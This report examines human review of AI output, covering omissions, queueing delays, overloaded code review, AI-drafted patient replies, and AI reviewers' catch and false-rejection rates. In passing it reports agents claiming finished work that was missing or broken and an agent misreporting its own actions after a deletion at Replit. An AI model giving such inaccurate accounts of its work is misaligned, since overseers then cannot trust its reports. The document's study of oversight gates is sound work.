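Omissions are hard to notice because the text can read well without the missing part. Suppose the old description of a down jacket warned customers not to tumble dry it, and the agent's friendlier version leaves the warning out. To catch the error, the product manager has to remember that the warning should be there or see the deletion in a comparison with the old version. A doctor checking an AI-written note of a consultation has no old version and may have to rely on her memory of the conversation.

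Omissions are also common. In the research that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, AI systems omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences and invented material in 1.47% of note sentences. Raters judged that 16.7% of the omissions and 44% of the inventions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

The best available comparison does not show that people catch fewer omissions than visible errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The paper did find that AI models that check clinical notes are particularly weak at catching omissions. It ran no human test of its own and treats the comparison as only indicative, a caution justified by the fact that the physicians saw just four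 faulty drafts.

Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. When a person writes about something he doesn't understand, the text is often vague or clumsy, which makes a careful reader suspicious. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the reviewer loses that warning. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI-written notes tend to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, so a reviewer who judges a note by how well it reads will overrate it.

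Programmers describe the same problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of the developers said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 39% said they often received output that was plausible but incorrect. Also, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. These are the developers' own impressions, so they don't measure how much fluency reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. They do show that many reviewers know about the problem, but knowing about it evidently isn't enough to solve it.

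### Checking work that somebody else did

A person who writes a product description learns things that never appear in it. If she found two conflicting data sheets for a jacket and chose one, she knows which sentence is doubtful, but the reviewer sees only the sentence. He can ask a colleague how sure she was. He can ask an agent too, but the deletion at Replit showed that an agent's explanation of its own actions is not reliable evidence.

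Reviewers had trouble understanding code changes before AI was writing them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of code review in which this was the reviewers' biggest difficulty. They also cite research in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

In their own survey of 203 developers, from August and September 2026, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code without fully understanding it, because a rewrite would take too long, and 46% worried that they might have to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own. Some reviewers may therefore miss errors because they knowingly approve code they haven't fully understood, rather than through inattention.

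Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not always review its actions carefully. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, such as running a privileged command or opening a file of passwords. The share was 67% among less careful code reviewers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewers can read the finished code, but the effects of an action may never appear in it, so they have to imagine what a command will do.

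Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Approving without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar and harmless. The survey asked people about their habits at a single point in time, so it can't establish what caused them.

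### What happens as the AI improves

Several of these causes become stronger as AI gets better. Faults become rarer, trust becomes more reasonable, and reviewers get less practice. Wu and colleagues attribute the last point to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that people get less practice at catching failures when a system fails less often.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a gate. A company's AI produces 1,000 outputs, and a person reviews all of them.

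| | Share of outputs with errors | Catch rate | Faulty outputs stopped | Faulty outputs that go live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 20% | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Somewhat better AI | 10% | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Much better AI | 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The reviewer catches 70% of the faults in the first row and only 30% in the last, but the share of outputs that go live with a fault falls from 6% to 0.7% because the AI makes far fewer mistakes. Even if he then stopped reading altogether, only 1% of outputs would go live with a fault. So better AI can make the output safer while making the reviewer less useful, as he goes from finding a fault in about every seven outputs he reads to finding one in every 333.

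The rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured follow the same pattern. When half of the trials contained a target, people missed a target in 3.5% of all trials. When 1% of the trials contained a target, people missed a much larger share of the targets, but these misses occurred in only 0.3% of all trials.

In the middle row, the AI makes half as many errors as before, but slightly more faults reach customers because the reviewer's catch rate has already fallen to 30%. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly reviewers relax compared with how quickly the AI improves, and nobody seems to have measured that at a human gate. The risk is greatest when a company upgrades to a model that has a better reputation but does only slightly better work.

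The table also gives all errors equal weight. If the better AI has stopped misspelling "jacket" but still confuses "water-resistant" with "waterproof", the seven faults that go live may do more harm than most of the earlier 60. A company that gets a better AI will also probably use it more. If the shop goes from 1,000 outputs a month to 10,000, the much better AI's inattentive reviewer will let through 70 faulty ones a month, ten more than before the improvement.

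## What does human review cost in time and delay?

Human review takes up working hours and delays finished work. A company can estimate the hours fairly easily. If the product manager spends 30 seconds on each of the 4,000 new descriptions, he needs about 33 hours, or four working days, and twice as many descriptions would take twice as long. The delay is less predictable. A reviewer who is busy for most of the day can keep up, but a little more work can lengthen the delay from an hour or two to a day.

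### How a little more work becomes a long queue

Suppose the shop's agent now produces small jobs throughout the day, such as a new product page or a corrected size chart. The product manager can review 50 of them in an eight-hour day, which gives him 9.6 minutes for each. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time between an item's arrival and his decision:

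average time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Items arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's day in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 day (96 minutes) | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |
| 55 | Over 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 5 every day |

Going from 45 to 49 items a day adds only 9% more work but makes the average delay five times as long. Items arrive irregularly, so the product manager sometimes has nothing to do for half an hour and then receives six items at once. He can't save the idle half hour for later. At 40 items a day he has enough slack to clear each burst quickly, but at 49 he has almost none. At 55 he never catches up. After 20 working days he has a backlog of 100 items, and a new one waits about two days.

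The formula assumes that one person reviews items in the order they arrive. It also assumes that items arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that nobody withdraws an item because it is taking too long. Real gates differ from this. If every review took exactly 9.6 minutes, for example, the wait before each review would be half as long.

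An unattended overnight run departs from the assumptions in the other direction, making the delay longer. If 40 items are waiting when the product manager arrives, the average item waits 0.41 day, or more than three hours, for a decision. That is about four times the delay for 40 items that arrive at random times during the day, although he does the same amount of work.

Sending work back also lengthens the queue. Suppose 45 new items arrive each day and the product manager returns one in ten for a single further attempt. He then has 49.5 items a day to review, and the average time for each pass rises from 0.2 day to about two days. A rule that cancels approvals when the live text changes also adds reviews, and the longer an item waits, the more likely that text is to change.

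Hurrying, on the other hand, greatly reduces the delay. With 49 items arriving each day, the product manager can cut the average delay from a full day to 80 minutes by spending 8.7 minutes on each item instead of 9.6. The people waiting for the work wouldn't see what he skipped to save that time, which might have been a second look at the punctuation or the check on whether the jacket is waterproof.

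### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and set no spending limit on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

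The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of active developers also grew, so the total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, which left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

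The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table converts the shares into approximate counts, because falling shares of a growing total are easy to misread. It starts with 100 pull requests before the increase and applies the later shares to the 310 after it.

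| What people did with the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without any written human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The increase in commented reviews therefore seems to have come mainly from having more reviewers.

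After the target was announced, the remaining human reviews took about 20% longer for AI-authored pull requests than for others, measured from the first human review to a merge or rejection. He and colleagues compared requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for their size. AI-authored requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent the extra time understanding and discussing the code. But the company decided which requests to label as AI-authored, and developers may have given AI the more complicated jobs.

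To see how the queue changed over time, the researchers looked at the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. They measured from the first saved change to the merge, so the figures include some time spent writing code. The threshold for the slowest tenth climbed to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026, which made the company's problem look solved.

For pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold rose from about 63 hours before the increase to a peak of 114, and it was still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer requests went through this slow queue, not because people reviewed everything faster. Late in the period, the company also started sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval. The requests that still received written comments may have been harder than before, which would explain part of their continuing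 delay.

### Did quality suffer?

The company's records show no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, or requests to undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The researchers warn that these measures are coarse and could miss a real decline.

Like the approval rate for permission prompts, a stable merge rate can't show that reviewers are still paying attention. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after release, but their share of all pull requests can fall even as developers undo more changes. This happened when reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times and all pull requests grew about 1.8 times.

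A team reverts a change only when somebody notices a fault and thinks undoing the change is better than repairing it. New code that is merely confusing may stay for years and slow every later change. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones because they didn't have the company's issue tracker.

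They did try an indirect check. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests. But the developers were also about five points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it does not link any particular fix to the change that made it necessary.

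The company was unusually well suited to AI coding, with many new projects and generous budgets, and the study covers no other firm. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a similar pattern in 2025 among more than 10,000 developers. Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) says that a 98% increase in merged pull requests coincided with a 91% increase in review time, while the organisations' overall delivery stayed flat.

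Review time in such data normally means elapsed time, not hours spent reading. If people had spent 91% longer reading each of nearly twice as many requests, their review work would have almost quadrupled. Faros AI also benefits if customers believe they have a bottleneck they need to measure. Its figures are evidence that review slows down when AI produces more code, but weaker evidence than the single-company study, which followed the same developers before and after they started using AI.

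### Reviewers who can refuse

Open-source maintainers can ignore or close a pull request. They usually have no production target from an employer, and many of their contributors are strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. 78% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones had become common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

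Many reviewers responded by setting conditions. Two-thirds said an AI-authored request had to pass its automated tests before they would start a detailed review, and 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose. Sixty-five percent said a vague AI-written description made them postpone or skip a review, and 51% said the same of a very large change that the contributor had not split up. About 13% said they now review AI-authored requests last.

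These conditions reduce the number of items that reach the reviewer and return some of the work to the contributor, who has to explain the change or split it up before anybody reads it. Reviewers' answers to the survey do not suggest that they accept AI-authored code without scrutiny. Only 20% were likely to accept an AI-authored reorganisation of existing code without further explanation when its tests passed, compared with 52% for the same kind of change from a person. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded a little differently. The answers are also self-reported, and reviewers may prefer to describe themselves as selective rather than careless.

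Project records offer some support. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 code repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the estimated rate without AI-generated contributions. In these projects, overloaded review did hold back some contributions, presumably including good work from newcomers, who then had to wait or gave up.

### Drafted replies to patients

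The queue in a doctor's inbox comes from patients, not AI. AI-drafted replies are meant to help the doctor answer patients' messages faster. But the doctor has to read the draft as well as the message, so the draft saves time only if it cuts writing time by more than it adds reading time.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the computer records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City. Between October 2023 and August 2024, the professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them. Replies that started from a draft had a 6.76% shorter turnaround time, or about 20 seconds per message according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

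The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. If the 19.4% refers to replies, as TechTarget's account suggests, only about four of every 100 drafts became the basis of a reply, and together those four saved about 80 seconds.

Reading the other 96 drafts could easily take longer than the 80 seconds saved. The researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message. If a nurse reads a message in 20 seconds, the draft takes her another 27, so reading three unused drafts would cancel the savings. Reading all 96 would take her about 43 minutes. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the unused drafts people read, and most professionals probably learned to skip them. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports the researchers' suggestion that future systems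 should write drafts only for messages where one is likely to help.

Other hospitals have struggled to find any overall time saving. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies, several of them from live use. One was a five-week trial at Stanford (Garcia and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, 2024). Another, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians at UC San Diego Health who had drafts with colleagues who did not. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital whose working language was not English.

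| Study | Who reviewed the drafts | How often they used them | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 75 healthcare professionals in New York City | 19.4% | Turnaround 6.76% shorter |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians at Stanford | 20% | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 52 physicians with drafts, compared with 70 without | No figure | Longer reading, no change in reply time |
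| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Physicians at a non-English-speaking hospital | 58% | Faster writing, longer reading, no overall saving |

The hospital in the last row used drafts in most replies, yet it didn't save much more time than the others. Its physicians wrote faster when they kept a good part of the draft, but they spent longer reading before they acted. This makes it less likely that drafts saved little time elsewhere only because clinicians ignored them.

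At Stanford, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved when they used AI drafts, although they worked no faster. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less taxing than writing. A hospital could reasonably keep the drafts for that reason, but it shouldn't expect them to free up time for other work.

### How much would a doctor have to change?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) approached the question by studying the drafts themselves. They had 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, and used 144,000 of them to train models. Their tests were much smaller, using three sets of 100 to 300 messages each, one of them partly synthetic.

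For each patient message, researchers compared an AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. Another AI model, checked against human experts, estimated how much of the draft the clinician could keep and how much she would have to add or delete. The best systems reduced the estimated editing by 25–26% compared with writing the whole reply. Models without special instructions or training generally did worse, writing too much medical explanation and rarely asking the patient a question. In one example, a draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea discussed her acid reflux drug and her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

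The researchers also used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. This reduced the estimated editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI did. So the measure seems to reflect differences in doctors' habits at least as much as faults in the drafts. A doctor who receives a sensible reply from a colleague would be unlikely to rewrite three-quarters of it just because she would have written it differently.

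Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. This could well be true of long, inaccurate drafts, but the study did not time anyone, and the university lists editing time as a subject for future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft offers a substantial benefit only if physicians need to edit less than 30% of it. He also has the impression that doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

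Real doctors may also edit much less than the Dartmouth measure implies. In Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, many physicians sent faulty drafts unedited, which presumably saved them time. A hospital that measures only response times couldn't tell whether replies got faster because the drafts improved or because doctors stopped checking them.

### What happens when the gate can't keep up

Under the queue formula, the backlog at a gate grows without limit when work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it. In practice, people usually change what they do before the backlog gets too large. An overloaded gate may seldom stop the flow of work, because reviewers start approving without reading or the company finds a way around them.

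The software company fits this account well in one respect. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own target, rose to 2.3 times their earlier level, so the gate did not keep merges from increasing. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by "routing work around substantive human review".

The evidence that reviewers approved requests without reading them is weaker. They approved about twice as many requests without comment as before, but they may have read those requests carefully, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems that people used to comment on. A test with planted faults could have settled this, but the study did not include one. Reviewers also did not treat reviewing AI-authored requests as a formality, since those requests were about as likely as others to receive a human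 review and drew slightly more comments.

Overload may not fully explain the move to automated review either. AI review overtook human review soon after the target was announced, but the steepest rise in AI-authored requests came months later, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A company so keen on AI would probably have introduced AI reviewers even if its engineers had had time to spare. Pressure from the queue better explains why the company later began approving some requests automatically, when delays had already grown.

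In the other settings, overloaded reviewers have an acceptable alternative to approving. Open-source maintainers postpone or refuse work. Clinicians often discard the AI's draft and write their own reply, so the patient still gets an answer but the draft is wasted. An employee whose company counts merged pull requests has less of an alternative, because every request he holds up counts against a colleague's total and perhaps his own.

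The shop's product manager is more like that employee than the open-source maintainer. If 55 items arrive each day and the shop's owner complains about the backlog, the manager will probably start reading faster. If that isn't enough, the owner may let some items skip review. The average delay will then fall, as it did at the software company in early 2026. The shop would also have to count the items nobody read to know whether the gate has recovered.

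## What helps reviewers catch more, and can AI do part of the checking?

A company can help reviewers by showing them the evidence for each claim, and AI can do some of that work. AI can also check output before a person sees it, but if it has nothing reliable to check against, it tends to either approve many faulty outputs or reject many sound ones. The evidence for most other measures, such as smaller batches, comes from reviewers' opinions or research on other tasks.

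### What developers say helps

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads at a large software company, and on a wider survey of the company's developers that received 2,590 usable responses. Of the 322 respondents who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

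This shift may not be an improvement. Some interviewees said AI tools now remove small errors, leaving people free to think about design. Others no longer had the time or patience to read line by line. One said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A product manager who made the same shift might ask whether a friendlier tone suits an outdoor brand without looking closely at any individual jacket.

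The developers surveyed also chose which measures, apart from AI review, had helped most. The table lists the six they chose most often, plus limits on size.

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
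| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone asks for a review | 41% | 15% |
| A standard process sends each change to a suitable reviewer | 26% | 12% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |

The ranking partly reflects how common each measure is, because developers apparently chose from those they had used or seen. Size limits were a top-two choice for 11% of developers, but only 18% had any experience of them. About six in ten of those with experience therefore put size limits in their top two, close to the two-thirds for authors' self-review.

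Of the developers who answered, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because a heavy load had pushed them to try it, and no measure of AI review use was associated with less difficulty. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate.

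None of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. Newman and colleagues warn that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness. The simulated inbox study gives good reason to take this warning seriously, since the physicians mostly trusted the AI drafts even though they missed most of the errors. The survey also covers a single company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

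### Smaller batches

Nobody seems to have measured how much a smaller batch raises the catch rate for AI output. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's test with permission prompts, where testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session. If fatigue caused that drop, reading 50 descriptions at a time would help the product manager, but he would need 80 sittings to finish the catalogue.

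The way he divides the catalogue may matter more than the size of each part. Suppose the shop sells 200 kinds of rain jacket and the review page puts them in their own batch. One in five descriptions in that batch makes a false "waterproof" claim, compared with one in 100 across the full catalogue. If he reads ten descriptions chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one false claim is about 90% for the jacket batch and about 10% for the full catalogue.

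He still has to notice it, but the higher share of faults should help him do that too, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Once he has found one false claim, he has a reason to check the same word on every other jacket.

### Planted test errors

Airport security software adds images of weapons to some X-rays of real bags and then shows the screener whether she spotted them. A gate could work the same way. The publishing service would add false claims to some descriptions on the review page, record which ones, and count how many the product manager rejects. It would have to restore the original text before promotion, and block publication if it couldn't, to keep the false claims off the website.

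This is the most direct way for a company to learn its own catch rate, although a small test gives only a rough answer. If the service plants 40 errors and the product manager finds 24, his measured rate is 60%, but his true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 75%. The result also applies only to the kind of error the shop planted, so someone who spots a wrong price every time may still accept a product wrongly described as "waterproof".

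Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare, but it would take many of them. Adding 40 to the existing 40 would raise the share of faulty descriptions only from 1% to 2%. Reaching 10% would take 360 planted errors, and in the labelling experiments people working alone still missed more than half of the targets at that rate. Airport screeners also get immediate feedback on each planted weapon, which may matter as much as how many are planted. No trial that measures either effect on people reviewing AI drafts has turned up.

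### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI when they see its answer first, so a gate can hide that answer until reviewers have committed to their own.

The teaching experts who tested EduPanel committed to their own scores before seeing the AI's. The planted errors rarely moved their scores in the wrong direction, but the experts objected to fewer than half of those errors. Scoring first may have protected their judgement without making them much better at spotting a bad score. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first, so even the protective effect is uncertain.

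The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. The product manager can't write 4,000 descriptions before reading the agent's. But he could use the manufacturer's data sheet to answer one question about each jacket, whether it is waterproof or water-resistant. At ten seconds each, 200 jackets would take him 33 minutes. The publishing service could then compare his answers with the new descriptions and list all 40 contradictions. This works only for questions the shop thought to ask, and only if the data sheets are right.

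### A second reader

Suppose two reviewers each miss 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 36% of faults (0.6 × 0.6), and together they catch 64%. If they always miss the same faults, together they catch 40%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Real pairs usually fall in between, even when they never confer, because some faults are hard for everybody to spot. For example, each reviewer might miss 30% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones. If half the faults are hard, each reviewer still misses 60% overall, but together they miss 9% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, or 45% of all faults. In the shop, 18 of the 40 false claims would then get through, instead of the 14 or so expected if the reviewers' misses were independent.

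The clearest count of shared misses comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which had several models review the same code changes, 55 of which were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at one setting missed 26 of the wrong changes, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at one setting missed 28. If their misses had been independent, about 13 wrong changes would have gotten past both models. Instead, 21 did, so adding Haiku to Opus would have reduced the misses only from 26 to 21.

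The 64% catch rate assumes that either reviewer can stop an output alone. If both must object, the catch rate falls to 16%, well below one reviewer's rate. But letting either reviewer stop an output also increases false rejections. If each rejects 10% of sound descriptions, as the teaching experts did with correct scores, and their errors are independent, the pair will reject 19%, or about 750 of the 3,960.

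Many teams don't have an independent second reader. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public pull requests on GitHub and found that 40.1% of the agent-written ones were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written requests was 21.5%. Whether agent-written requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

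In the shop, the second reader should be someone other than the employee who ordered the rewrite, and should look for something different from the first reader. If the product manager reads the new text, his colleague could start from the data sheets, without seeing the manager's decision. If both skim the same page for awkward sentences, they will probably both miss the problem with the jackets.

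### AI that shows a person where to look

The best measured result for AI assistance comes from the review of requests for default judgments, which US judges can issue against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each debt collector's request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of a sample of these requests. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had granted all six.

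The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built an assistant that reads the case files and recommends whether to mark each requirement as satisfied. It shows quotes or tables from the files with every recommendation and lets the user open the original page. Before displaying a quote, it searches the original document for the words and discards the quote if it can't find them.

In one study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding. Those with the assistant were also 25.9% faster.

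Accuracy reflects both missed failures and false rejections, but the published rates allow a rough separation. Each group made decisions on 89 requirements that the case failed to meet. The unaided students caught 67 of these (75%) and the aided students caught 75 (84%). The unaided students wrongly rejected about 11% of the requirements that the case did meet, compared with about 6% for the aided students. Because met requirements were far more common, roughly nine-tenths of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false rejections. The aided students caught one fewer failure than the unaided students on one requirement, the debtor's address.

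The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but repeated some that unaided students avoided. On most requirements, they were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although that difference could be due to chance. This is a better outcome than in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, where people who checked an AI's answers did no better than the AI alone. The results may differ because of what the reviewers could verify. A law student can compare a quoted payment date with the original page in a few seconds, while an untrained person reading a fluent argument about contract law has nothing so definite to compare. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could reduce this reliance.

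The trial has limits. The team tested its own assistant, and the participants were students with more time than court staff get. When the ten minutes ran out, the website counted every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so the unaided students, who were slower, could have missed some problems because they ran out of time.

The shop's equivalent would be a review page that shows the relevant line of the data sheet beside the word "waterproof". An AI could find the line, but a program should copy it from the sheet so that the AI can't invent the evidence.

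### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read all 4,000 descriptions without getting bored. In Anthropic's test, a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The software company that doubled its output already used AI tools to review most of its pull requests. But in several tests from 2026, AI reviewers' results depended heavily on the model and on what it was given to check against.

The highest catch rate comes from a system that writes software for X-ray astronomy. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), by Fang Zhou, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, describes the system. An AI agent writes a new analysis tool, which must pass automatic checks and a review by another company's model before a person decides whether to promote it to the trusted version of the code. Zhou planted 65 defects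 to test the automatic checks and the AI reviewer. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47, so one defect got past both.

The same reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. Zhou tried eight models as reviewers, and they caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects while rejecting 0 to 40 of the sound changes. Most objections from the strictest models were about inadequate tests, and many of these were valid even though the changes contained no planted defect. The catch rate may be too high because Zhou took 11 of the defects from problems that the system's AI reviewer had already found in earlier work.

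Shen and colleagues studied a harder kind of fault: code changes that had passed a standard set of tests but failed a stricter one. Three Claude models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a tool for building websites, at three levels of effort. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones. More effort generally helped. For example, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

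Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 named the defect that the stricter test exposed but approved the change anyway. The models had instructions to reject only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and some may have decided that the defect didn't matter. They may often have been right, since a later AI check judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement in only six cases, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those six.

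A gate can use an AI reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. In at least another 52 of those approvals, the model's comments included a specific concern about how the code worked, which brings the total to 163. A gate that held every change with such a comment would have stopped about 74% of the wrong changes instead of 41%. It would also have stopped some correct ones, but Shen and colleagues didn't count the comments on correct changes, so the number is unknown. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes software with an AI review gate of this kind, though their result does little to promote it.

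Missing work is especially hard for an AI reviewer to catch when it sees only the change. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues at Berkeley and Virginia Tech used relatively weak models to review code from stronger ones. A small model that saw only the changed lines accepted all nine changes that left out required behaviour. Giving GPT-4.1 an organised but unchecked summary of possible problems made it reject more changes without making it better at telling good work from bad. It caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable changes.

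The reviewers did much better when they received the results of the official tests, and two of the six models judged all 122 changes correctly. But those tests also defined which changes were correct, so this was close to giving the reviewers the answers, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. With tests that a company could generate itself, the reviewer caught 76–80% of defects but rejected 66–67% of sound changes, which is only slightly better than rejecting 70% of all changes at random.

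*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a related problem. Models systematically tend to overcorrect when they judge code against its requirements without running tests. The paper links this bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes, so asking an AI for a more thorough report may produce more false rejections.

| Study | Who ran it | What the AI reviewed | Faults caught | Sound work rejected |
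|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The physicist who built the system | 47 planted defects that had passed automatic checks, and 69 sound changes | 66–98%, depending on the model | 0–58% |
| Shen and colleagues | Mostly staff of a company with an AI review product | 55 wrong and 35 correct code changes | 22–55%, depending on model and effort | 6–20% |
| Guo and colleagues, without official tests | University researchers | 180 code changes by AI agents | 76–80% | 66–67% |

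The rows use different faults and different standards for "sound", so they do not rank the models.

### Why a related model may miss the same faults

A language model learns from a large body of text and then from further training on what counts as a good answer. Models from one company usually share much of both. If the text omits a rule or gets it wrong, one model may write code that breaks the rule, and a related model may miss the error when reviewing it. Research that Zhou cites also found that models tend to favour their own output.

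*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find bugs when they have only the code. Zietsman, an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of 15 short functions and had AI models review each function five times. Claude caught all the textbook programming errors every time. For bugs that broke rules from specialist fields, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how well the reviewer could infer the rule from the code. For example, Claude never noticed that a function calculated interest rates by a method that bond traders don't use. The code was tidy and consistent, and nothing in it indicated which method traders expect.

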